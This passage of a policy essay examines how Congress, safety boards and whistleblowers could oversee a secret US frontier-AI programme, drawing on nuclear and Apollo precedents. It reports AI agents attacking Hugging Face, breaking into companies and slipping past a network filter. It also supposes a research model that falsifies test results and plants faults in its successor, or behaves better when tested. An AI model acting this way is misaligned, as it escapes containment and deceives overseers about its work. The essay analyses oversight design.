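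Hastings-Woodhouse worries about people like the colleague, because experts disagree widely about when AI dangers will arrive. She points to a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, are more comfortable with the existing phrase, arguing that courts haven't required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. They contrast the phrase with California's SB 53, which protects safety warnings only if they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

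Both arguments have force because they concern different parts of the test. Sayidali and colleagues are right that the danger doesn't have to be enormous, but it probably does have to be fairly concrete. Courts have little experience of applying the test to frontier AI, so an engineer can't be sure in advance whether a danger will qualify. A looser test would be easier to justify for reports to inspectors general, GAO and cleared committee staff, who can keep a mistaken warning secret, than for reports to the press.

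### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Republican U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would give AI workers their own federal protection. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could raise these concerns with regulators, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, or a manager able to deal with the problem.

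The bill would protect an engineer who tells Congress about a danger if she reasonably believed her employer had failed to respond to it. She may have trouble showing such a failure if she reports the danger the day after discovering it. Congress could remove this doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the labour secretary and, if there was no final decision after 180 days, could take the case to a federal court and have a jury trial. A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. A contract could not waive these rights or require the worker to go through private arbitration first.

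Recent disputes at OpenAI show why these terms matter. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked almost $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. The bill would help by adopting the burden of proof used in aviation law. A worker would have to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

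The bill has weaknesses for a secret programme. It protects only "lawful" acts and doesn't explain how to report classified information, so an engineer would have to work out from other laws whether she may tell a particular senator. It prohibits retaliation by employers, but in a classified project the government can take away her clearance. It doesn't name GAO among the recipients of reports, although the existing law for contractors does.

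Twenty-two groups have backed the bill in a letter to the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. His bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and Congress hadn't finished the defence bill at the start of December. If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before the new Congress sits in January, the sponsors will have to start again.

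### Leaks and sabotage

An engineer who reports a safety failure to a cleared inspector general is not leaking, but a programme's managers will still fear that easier reporting leads to more leaks. An emergency message about a failed safeguard is valuable to a spy, and each new recipient might lose it, sell it or pass it to a journalist. The risk is manageable if the message describes what failed and leaves out how to exploit it. Overseers could then read the technical details at a secure site.

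A safety concern can still become public when the official route is blocked. The Associated Press obtained Peck's confidential objection and published its contents in August 2014, more than a year after he had filed it and while his appeal was still open. Edward Snowden, a contractor who gave journalists a huge collection of National Security Agency documents in 2013, claimed that the law hadn't protected people like him. The House Intelligence Committee rejected this and said he could have gone to Congress. Nobody can know whether a safer channel would have changed his mind, but it would have given other contractors with milder grievances a way to report them.

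Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that an insider could try to slow the project by pretending to be concerned about safety. She is discussing staff who can halt a training run, where a false alarm might waste millions of dollars of computing time. A false report would waste far less. If one in a hundred of a programme's 5,000 staff sent a mistaken emergency message each year, and each message took ten people half a day to resolve, the total would be about 2,000 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. A saboteur would have to send a great many messages to do real damage, and the operators of the channel would soon notice where they came from.

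The larger danger is that managers will cite the threat of sabotage to discredit an honest engineer whose warning turns out to be wrong. Investigators should therefore ask whether the engineer believed the warning and had some reason to. Knowingly lying to federal officials is already a crime.

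## Correcting the programme without stopping it

When overseers learn that a safeguard has failed, they want it repaired. The programme's managers may agree but say they have no time to stop, while some critics will say the work should never have started. How hard overseers should push for the repair depends on how much delay it would actually cause and how dangerous that delay would be.

### The argument from speed

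The case against intrusive oversight has three premises:

1. Oversight delays the work.
2. Delay lets a rival take the lead.
3. Trailing a rival is more dangerous than having a flawed system at home.

Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, set out the last two premises in an October 2026 interview with the Wall Street Journal. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent ‘overregulation’*. He argued that coming second would increase the risks from America's adversaries and that being first would make it easier to deal with them. The first premise is implicit in the Force's charter, which requires it to prevent "overregulation" that would stifle innovation.

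Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion with the industry, as risk models did in finance (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*). On 30 September he rejected a pause on advanced models, comparing AI to aviation and saying that the country had promoted flying and safety together (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The comparison also supports his critics, because US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019 after two crashes, while other airliners kept flying.

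The first premise lumps together very different activities. An auditor who reads test results during a training run takes up some staff time but doesn't delay the run. A check that must finish before the run starts does take time, but it may also save some:

*net delay = time the check takes − (chance of a serious fault × chance the check finds it × time the fault would waste)*

A check delays the programme only if it takes more time than it saves. Suppose a check takes two weeks and finds half of all serious faults, and each undetected fault wastes 26 weeks. If one run in ten has such a fault, the check saves 1.3 weeks on average, so it delays the programme by 0.7 weeks per run. If one run in five has one, the check saves 2.6 weeks and shortens the programme by 0.6 weeks per run. These numbers are invented, and managers and overseers would probably disagree about the real ones.

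A programme with a larger lead can take a longer delay without losing it. President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If that means nine months, and both countries move at the same speed, the United States would keep its lead after a two-week check but lose it after twenty in a row. A rival that can steal the model could catch up even without a delay.

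Governments may also misjudge how close a rival is. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed its haste on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. She also cites the panic over R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. American technology shares fell sharply, but later analysis suggested that the model's performance could have been predicted from existing trends. Two examples can't establish that such estimates are usually too high, but they support her proposal to keep the people who track rivals separate from the people building the AI, who have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

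The second premise is more convincing if AI systems start to speed up AI research. A country that reaches that point a few months early could then extend its lead instead of just keeping it, so even a short delay might do serious harm. Clayton also has more than one rival in mind. After the Force's first meeting, he named Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*).

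The third premise is the most doubtful because whether it holds depends on the flaw. A model that sometimes gives bad legal advice is plainly less dangerous than a hostile government with a much better model. A model that its own developers can't control may be more dangerous than either, and being built by Americans doesn't make it safer. Clayton's argument works best for flaws that people can find and repair after the model is in use.

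Even if all three premises are true, they are mainly reasons not to stop the work, and they give managers little reason to refuse an auditor a document.

### The case for stopping some work

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, rejects the third premise outright. When the US-China Commission proposed its programme, he called the race to AGI "a suicide race" (Tegmark, 2024, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*). He argued that a system better than people at all mental work would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very quickly. In his view, nobody knows how to control such a system and a race leaves no time to find out, so the first country to build one would also be the first to lose control. He wants the United States to build powerful tools for science, industry and defence instead.

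Tegmark claims more agreement among scientists than there is. Anthropic, for instance, has said that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. But this uncertainty also weakens Clayton's argument, because someone who doesn't know whether a system can be controlled can't be confident that having it first is the safer choice.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to turn a view like Tegmark's into law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. According to The Standard, the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations and would bar anyone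 from training, modifying or fine-tuning them during the pause. Reckless violations of some provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison.

The staffing condition would give whoever controls appointments considerable influence over the length of the pause. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by rushing weak appointments through, and senators who liked it could prolong it by refusing to confirm anyone. The ban on modifying models, read literally, would stop engineers from retraining a model to remove a dangerous fault, so a pause of this kind also needs an exception for repairs.

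It is unclear whether the proposed ban on superintelligence would bind a government programme. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary, Sanders and Casar said that "no person or entity" could develop superintelligence, but US courts usually presume that "person" in a statute doesn't include the federal government. A law meant to restrain an emergency programme should name federal agencies.

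*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. If the early election counts hold, Democrats will have majorities in both chambers but fall far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach is necessary".

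### From a finding to a full stop

Overseers who don't want to ban the work, but don't want to leave it alone either, have several powers to choose from.

| Power | Who can use it in the United States | Main cost | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding | GAO, inspectors general, committees, safety boards | Auditors' time, and some risk of exposing a weakness | Managers ignore it |
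| Compulsory written answer by a deadline | Any body that a law entitles to one | Some of the engineers' time | The answer is late, empty or missing |
| Money withheld until a report arrives | Congress, by law | May hold up useful work, including repairs | An empty report releases the money |
| Partial stop | Managers, the president, or a board with legal authority | Idle computers and a delay to one part of the work | Managers define it too narrowly or move the work elsewhere |
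| Full stop | The president, or Congress by law | Everything halts, including safety research | Nobody dares to use it, or a rival carries on |

Overseers can publish findings often because doing so disrupts the programme little. In a secret programme, however, the findings may be available only to cleared legislators, which removes most of the embarrassment that makes managers act. Requiring a written answer helps, because managers must then either accept the finding or record their reasons for rejecting it. The deadline for that answer has to suit the pace of the technology. US agencies have 180 days to tell Congress what they will do about a GAO recommendation, and an AI programme could train and start using a model in that time.

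Withholding money works best when the loss falls on the people who owe a report. The defence bill for fiscal 2026 held back a quarter of the travel budget for Defense Secretary Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave Congress unedited video of its strikes on boats, along with some overdue reports. This put pressure on the secretary without delaying any weapons. In an AI programme, Congress could withhold the leaders' travel money or the fee for a contractor's managers. Withholding the budget of a team repairing a safeguard would be foolish because it would delay the repair.

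A congressional committee can't order a partial or full stop on its own because of the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had suspended Jagdish Rai Chadha's deportation because it would cause him hardship. The law then let either chamber of Congress overrule such decisions, and the House did so in 1975. The Court held by 7 votes to 2 that this one-chamber veto was unconstitutional, because an act of Congress that changes people's legal rights or duties must pass both chambers and then go to the president, who may veto it.

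An order to halt a training run would change the programme's legal duties in the same way. Congress can't avoid this problem by giving the power to GAO. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court ruled that the comptroller general, who heads GAO, can't exercise executive power because only Congress can initiate his removal.

Congress can still decide in advance when work must stop. It could pass a law that forbids any training run above a certain size until 15 days after the committees receive the test plan. The *Chadha* decision left "report and wait" rules like this one intact. Congress could also create a board inside the executive branch with the power to halt a run. Officials have often obeyed committee objections that have no legal force, because the same committees will write their next budget. This informal power is weakest when the president strongly wants the work to continue.

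### A safety board that can't close a plant

The US Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 as an independent adviser to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, where much of the work is secret. The Board has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The agency is small, with $42 million in funding in fiscal 2025 (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026), and it covers about 100 facilities at ten active sites (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025).

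The Board can investigate, hold hearings and issue formal recommendations. The energy secretary must answer each recommendation but may reject it, and the Board can't fine anyone or close a plant. It therefore relies on the first two powers in the table.

These powers have sometimes been enough. In 2009 the Board warned that an earthquake followed by a fire at the plutonium building in Los Alamos could expose people outside to far more radiation than the department's guideline allowed. The department accepted the recommendation, removed flammable material and moved plutonium into stronger containers, and the building stayed in use. But progress can be slow. The Board was still reporting on the building's safety in October 2025, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025).

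Even a rejected recommendation can have some effect. After the department rejected the Board's 2019 recommendation on the tritium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, the Board required yearly reports on how the department was improving the plant's safety systems. But the Board did not receive the report due in April 2026.

The Board's usefulness depends on access, which the department has tried to limit before. In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which replaced rules that the Board had helped to write. The Board's staff found that the order could limit oversight to 29 percent of the facilities and leave the Board no role at the underground waste store in New Mexico. That September the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2018) complained to the energy secretary that the order wrongly weakened the Board's ability to do its job.

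The Department of Energy replied that it would continue to provide information in accordance with the law, and that it would share material from internal deliberations once it had reached a decision. Officials need to be able to discuss half-formed ideas without an outsider in the room. But a safety adviser who sees a plan only after the decision has to persuade officials to reverse it, which is harder and usually more expensive than changing a draft.

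GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) largely supported the Board, finding that the order restricted access in ways the law did not and departed from long-standing practice. The department had revised the order by then, but the revision didn't remove the concerns, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020). Congress eventually told the two agencies to write down how they would work together, and they signed an agreement in 2022.

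The agreement didn't last in practice. In July 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that its problems with access were the worst in its history. The department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months, some for information the Board's staff had received for years. The staff lost access to a regular call about safety at the weapons sites. When they asked for the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, the department said the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes". The Board couldn't complete a review of the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current.

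The Board was also losing members. It fell to two in January 2025 and to one, Patricia Lee, that October. The Spokesman-Review reported GAO's finding that after a year without a quorum of three, the Board could essentially offer only nonbinding advice. The secretary never had to follow the Board's formal recommendations, but he did have to answer them, and that duty is mainly what distinguishes the Board from a consultant. GAO had also found that quarrels among earlier members damaged the Board's work, so the president isn't responsible for all of its problems.

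An AI programme could copy the Board's technical staff and its right to an answer, but the law should protect both better. The July letter already treats long-overdue requests as refusals. Congress could make this automatic, so that a request unanswered after ten days counted as a refusal and the committees heard of it immediately instead of every six months. Empty seats are a harder problem, and the best remedy depends on the board's powers.

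### The Apollo stand-down

NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire in January 1967 is a good example of a partial stop. The agency had planned to launch its first Apollo crew that February, but no Apollo crew flew until Apollo 7 on 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire.

The rest of the programme carried on. NASA first launched its Saturn V moon rocket in November 1967, without a crew, and tested an uncrewed lunar lander in January 1968. On the second Saturn V flight, that April, the rocket shook violently and two of its engines shut down early, so engineers discovered serious faults while nobody was aboard. Astronauts landed on the moon in July 1969, within President Kennedy's deadline.

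The 20-month halt in crewed flights after the Apollo 1 fire probably delayed the Moon landing by much less than 20 months, because the lunar lander was late anyway. NASA's managers, not Congress, ordered the halt. They did so after three deaths that they couldn't hide, and a near miss might not have had the same effect. The Soviet Union also flew no crews for 18 months after the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in the crash of Soyuz 1 in April 1967. A rival in a hurry has accidents too, so a country that pauses its programme doesn't always lose as much ground as it seems to.

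Apollo's work was easy to divide, since engineers could still learn a great deal by launching a rocket without a crew. An AI programme needs similar divisions, planned before anything goes wrong, such as training without internet access or testing without real targets.

### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies paused parts of their work several times in 2026, always voluntarily. On 18 August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models OpenAI was preparing to release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run restarted.

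Anthropic's stop differed in scope because the company continued with other work. On 31 August it said that it had halted cybersecurity tests involving outside systems and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It halted the tests because its models had broken into real companies during them.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, but it didn't set a date.

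These pauses weaken the claim that a frontier developer can't realistically stop anything. They also suggest that safety failures can delay work by weeks even when no overseer intervenes. But each company chose what to stop and decided when it was safe to restart, and outsiders had little way to check these decisions. The September failure came less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The causes may have been unrelated, but neither a company under commercial pressure nor a government programme under political pressure should be the only judge of whether its repairs have worked.

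### A board that could refuse permission

Hastings-Woodhouse would give that judgement to a civilian board of technical experts. An act of Congress would give the board binding authority, which the nuclear Safety Board lacks. It would decide whether the project could train a model at a new level of computing power and whether staff could use a finished model for particular kinds of research. It would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors have.

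She would confine the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, so that a handful of experts wouldn't be running foreign policy. She admits that the boundary is blurred, because a member who believes China is about to win may accept a weaker safety argument without noticing. Finding suitable members would also be difficult, because many distinguished AI researchers have never studied catastrophic risks. She suggests recruiting from independent organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and from people who test defence technology.

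Each large model would have to pass several checkpoints:

- before the main training run begins;
- after that run and before further training to shape the model's behaviour;
- before anyone in the project uses the model for research or other work;
- whenever the model would gain access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the engineers would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The board would need a supermajority to approve it. Smaller, reversible decisions would need only a simple majority.

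The voting rule could also help with empty seats. If the law required four votes to proceed, however many members were in office, a board that had shrunk to two, as the nuclear Safety Board did, couldn't approve anything. A president who wanted the project to continue would have to fill the seats. If the law instead required a share of sitting members, he could leave the sceptics' seats empty. The drawback of a fixed number is that senators who opposed the project could halt it by refusing to confirm anyone. Even so, the project would stop by default instead of continuing without a check.

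Safety cases are common in the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designers to show that a large meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. A number like that is much harder to support for an AI model. Testers would need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below one in 10,000. Computers can run that many, but the result is worthless if the tests don't resemble real use or if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better.

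Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She concludes that pauses will probably be necessary and that her rules would delay AGI. The delay is a consequence of requiring evidence before taking the next step, though supporters of the argument from speed would call it a fatal defect. Anyone who wants the project to proceed without that evidence should say how much risk they accept.

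Two other teams would check the work between votes. An internal audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general with technical staff, would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint. It would have no say over what to build, so it would have less reason to adjust its estimates to fit a decision. In 1983, the National Research Council similarly advised US agencies to separate estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it. But it didn't recommend separate staff, because it feared that the two groups would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separate teams that meet every week.

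Her emergency rules would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run by calling a designated senior colleague, who would carry out the order. This colleague would have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would have to justify the halt in writing within about an hour, and news of a credible threat would reach the board and a senior official a few hours later. Only the board could make the final decision to resume training or extend the pause. The president could also order a halt, through the same colleague.

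Toyota has long let production-line workers pull a cord to stop the line when they see a fault. A false alarm in an AI project would cost more. If a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a six-hour halt wastes $1.2 million. Twenty such false alarms a year would waste $24 million, a small part of a programme costing billions. A week's halt would waste almost $34 million, so longer pauses should require more senior approval. The project should also have a deputy on duty, because the arrangement could fail if a single contact doesn't answer the telephone.

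### When the faulty model does the research

These rules are easiest to apply when the faulty model is separate from the people and tools needed to repair it. Suppose instead that the programme uses a model to write most of its code, run its experiments and help design its successor. An auditor then discovers that the model has been altering some test results.

Hastings-Woodhouse's rules would address part of this problem. The board would already have approved the model for particular kinds of research and could withdraw that approval. But her emergency halt applies to training runs, and this model has finished its training. The halt would also have to cover models in use, and engineers would need to stop every running copy and cancel its passwords.

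A bigger difficulty is that the evidence may be unreliable. The model may have written the tests that its safety case relies on, and it may have introduced faults into its successor. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the risk team could use the project's own models to make forecasts, if the board agreed, but in this case the team couldn't trust those forecasts. Staff may also routinely let the model draft their reports, including those to the board. The emergency channel and the auditors' tools should therefore work without the model.

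People would have to go back over its work, and the time needed depends on how far it has outrun them:

*months of checking per month of research = speed-up ÷ how much faster people can check work than do it*

If the model makes research 30 times faster and people can check work three times as fast as they could do it themselves, they need ten months to check one month of the model's research. Overseers under pressure would check only a sample, and might well miss a few carefully hidden changes. If the model made research only three times faster, people could keep pace. This is a good reason to set a hard limit on how much internal models may accelerate research, as Hastings-Woodhouse wants, although she doesn't propose a figure. A limit based on the programme's measured capacity for checking would be easier to defend than a round number.

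A partial stop is still possible if the programme has prepared for one. The programme could keep an older model with its own safety case, and enough staff who can work without the new model. Suppose the new model makes research three times as fast as people alone and the older one makes it twice as fast. Six weeks on the older model would set the work back by two weeks, whereas a full stop would set it back by six. The older model might share the new one's fault, particularly if its training was similar, so the auditors would have to test it first. Without a usable fallback, halting the research model would stop most of the programme, and managers would strongly resist it.

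The argument from speed is most appealing here, because a rival whose research model works could pull ahead during the pause. But its third premise is also weakest here. Unlike a fault in an ordinary product, which stays in that product until somebody repairs it, a fault in a research model may pass into every later system, including those the government relies on to stay ahead.

Casar says his bill targets research in which models build better versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A ban would avoid this hard case, but the words "without human input" could let a programme evade it by having an engineer approve each step, even if the engineer understood very little of it. A board with access to the records could check how long each approval took and how often the engineer refused.

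## Which legislative committee should oversee it

A safety board or an auditor can find a fault in an emergency programme, but only Congress can change the law governing the programme or cut its budget. Somebody in Congress therefore has to read the board's and auditor's reports and be ready to act. Congress could leave this to its existing committees, set up a temporary committee to investigate, or create a permanent joint committee with members from both chambers and its own legal right to information.

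The committee needs access to the programme's records, the expertise to understand them and the ability to act quickly. It also has to stay independent of the programme's managers and tell the public as much as secrecy allows. Congress has used each kind of committee to oversee large military programmes, and none did well on all five requirements.

### Existing committees

Existing committees can start at once. In early September, about seven weeks after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, Senator Josh Hawley told the company that his subcommittee on disaster management was investigating it, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The subcommittee did not have to wait for a resolution or hire a staff first. The armed services and intelligence committees also have staff with security clearances who know the agencies well.

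When several agencies share a programme, each committee sees only part of it. Suppose the Energy Department owns the computers, the Pentagon pays for the training and an intelligence agency uses the model. One committee learns that a safety test is late, another that the Pentagon has brought forward the release date, and a third that users have noticed odd answers from the model. None of these facts is alarming alone, and nobody is responsible for considering them together.

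Congress's inquiry into how restricted Nvidia chips may have reached China shows how untidy oversight can become when several committees share an issue. Statements collected in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) suggest that at least seven committees, or their senior Democrats, had taken up the matter by the end of November. The House Intelligence Committee expected to join an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 1 December, but its Republican chair, Rick Crawford, kept it out. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports, citing party sources, that Democrats had no part in that decision. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, said that its regular intelligence briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to ask how the chips got to China. He was defending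 his own committee, but it is hard to see how excluding it helped the interviewers.

There is something to be said for overlap. If three committees each have a 30 percent chance of noticing a fault and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is

*1 − 0.7³ = 66 percent*

The figure stays close to 30 percent if all three rely on the same official's briefing. Managers also find it harder to win over several committees than one, because the chairs want different things.

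### The Truman Committee

The best-known temporary committee is the one Senator Harry Truman led during the Second World War. The Senate set it up in March 1941 to investigate defence contracts, after Truman had driven about 10,000 miles to look at military sites and come back convinced that contractors were wasting public money. President Roosevelt supported it partly because a hostile member of the House wanted to run a similar inquiry.

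The Truman Committee started with $15,000, of which $9,000 went to the salary of its chief counsel, Hugh Fulton. Truman borrowed staff, and by June he had ten investigators and ten assistants. He investigated army camp construction first because he expected to find waste there quickly, and he used the results to ask the Senate for more money.

Most inquiries started with letters from workers and the public. Investigators checked whether a complaint was true, and a senator took charge of it at one of the committee's fortnightly meetings. Senators and investigators then visited the factory or building site and talked to managers and workers. Before publishing a report, the committee sent a copy to the people it criticised, which gave them a chance to act first. In January 1942 Roosevelt saw an early copy of a severe report on the Office of Production Management, which had two heads and was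 running war production badly. He abolished the office just before the report came out.

Truman kept the committee away from military strategy. During the Civil War, a joint committee of Congress had pressed President Lincoln to fight more aggressively and called officers away from their duties to testify. Truman studied its record and decided to do the opposite. An AI committee could likewise examine whether safeguards work and leave Congress as a whole to decide whether to race China. But if the schedule itself is causing failures, a committee that can't question strategy may have to treat each one as a separate accident.

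The committee found dangerous faults as well as waste. In 1943 it reported that a Wright Aeronautical plant in Ohio had been selling defective aircraft engines that Army inspectors had passed. The Army denied this at first, but later convicted three of its officers of neglect of duty. The inspectors were supposed to be the check on the company, so it took someone independent of both to expose the failure.

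Estimates of the committee's savings usually run from $10 billion to $15 billion, against a budget that grew to $360,000 over three years. The savings figure is weak because it depends on what the war would have cost without the committee, which nobody could observe, and some of the waste would presumably have come to light anyway. The total is conceivable, at 3 to 5 percent of the roughly $300 billion in US war spending. But a more believable number comes from General Brehon Somervell, who ran camp construction and had said the committee was "formed in iniquity for political purposes". He later acknowledged that its work on military construction had saved $250 million, which is about 2 percent of the usual estimate but almost 700 times what the committee cost.

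War Department leaders predicted that the committee would slow the war effort. After Pearl Harbor, Stimson called it a needless drag, and Patterson urged Roosevelt to have the Senate abolish it. Roosevelt praised it in public instead. The committee held 432 public hearings by 1948, and its published reports were all unanimous, which made the findings hard to dismiss as partisan.

These methods suited camps and factories that thousands of people could see, but they failed at the plutonium works, where Truman dropped his inquiry at Stimson's request. A secret AI programme would prompt fewer letters from the public, and its officials could refuse to admit investigators. The committee also depended heavily on two men, who both left in August 1944 when Truman ran for vice president. Their successors could learn fairly quickly how to inspect a housing project, but new leaders of an AI committee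 would need longer to learn how to question a frontier laboratory.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war, Congress never again wanted to know so little about a programme it was paying for. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the bomb plants to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. Each chamber supplied nine members, no more than five of them from the same party.

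The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a broad legal right to information. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed" of all the Commission's activities, without waiting to be asked. In 1954 Congress put the same duty on the Defense Department for its atomic work and required every other agency to supply what the committee asked for. The committee could issue subpoenas and hire its own experts. Unlike other joint committees, it could also send bills to both chambers, and nearly all atomic legislation passed through it.

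This access let the committee find a fault that the executive had tolerated. In late 1960 some of its members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory. At a German base they saw fighter-bombers on the runway carrying American nuclear weapons, guarded by one young American soldier. The United States was supposed to have custody of the weapons, but the soldier could hardly have stopped a pilot from taking off. Agnew took the problem to weapons engineers, who adapted a coded switch to lock the bombs. The committee reported to President Kennedy in February 1961, and in June 1962 he ordered such locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO forces.

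The visit resembled one of Truman's, except that the members were allowed inside and had brought someone who understood what was there. It also led to a repair that left the weapons in service. A newspaper reporter or an ordinary committee would have had little chance of seeing those aircraft.

However, the law didn't make the Atomic Energy Commission volunteer bad news. In June 1956 its panel of safety experts advised that there wasn't enough evidence to be sure that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The Commission kept the report to itself, but one of its five members, Thomas Murray, told Congress about the warning. When Senator Clinton Anderson, the joint committee's chair, asked for the report, the Commission offered it on condition that he keep it confidential. He refused, and the Commission issued the building permit that August. The next year, his committee wrote a law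 that required the panel to review every power reactor and publish its advice. Anderson got further than Truman because he could change the law, but he still depended on a dissenting commissioner to learn that the report existed.

The committee was also involved in a security lapse. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a document about the hydrogen bomb on a train to Washington, and investigators never found it. The document came from a history that the committee's staff had compiled largely to show that the government had moved too slowly on the bomb.

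The most serious charge against the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is that it became an advocate for the programme it oversaw, and there is good evidence for this. Its chair in 1949, Senator Brien McMahon, lobbied President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee also backed a nuclear-powered bomber that had cost the government about $1 billion and had never flown under nuclear power when Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Several leading members came from states with large atomic sites, including Clinton Anderson of New Mexico and Henry Jackson of Washington. When outside scientists were questioning reactor safety in the early 1970s, the committee's leaders mostly sided with the industry.

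One defence of enthusiasts as overseers is that they ask better questions. Anderson wanted nuclear power to succeed, which gave him a reason to worry about a bad reactor. Enthusiasm may also have helped the committee learn its subject, since few legislators spend 20 years on something that bores them. But the committee wrote the programme's laws and supported its projects, so any failure of the programme was partly its own. Secrecy made this worse by leaving members with few informed people to talk to outside the agency and its contractors. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into a safety regulator and a development agency. It abolished the joint committee in 1977 and divided its work among ordinary committees.

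### A watcher without a stake

| | Existing committees | Temporary investigating committee | Permanent joint committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Each sees its own agencies' part | Good for open sites, poor for secret ones | Can cover every agency, if a law says so |
| Expertise | Strong on the agencies, weak on frontier AI | Hires quickly and then loses people | Builds up over years |
| Speed | Starts at once but is slow to combine findings | Quick after a short delay | Slow to create, quick afterwards |
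| Independence | Mixed, because members have local interests | Strong, because it has no part in the programme | Strong at first and likely to fade |
| Openness | Varies with the chair | Strong, since publicity is its main weapon | Weak, unless the law requires open hearings |

Access to information matters most for a secret programme, because expertise and speed are of little use to a committee that doesn't know what has happened. This favours the joint committee. Congress could also fairly easily reduce that committee's main fault by separating the right to information from control over the work. A new joint committee could see everything the programme's managers see, while the existing committees alone would keep the power to write the programme's founding law and recommend its budget.

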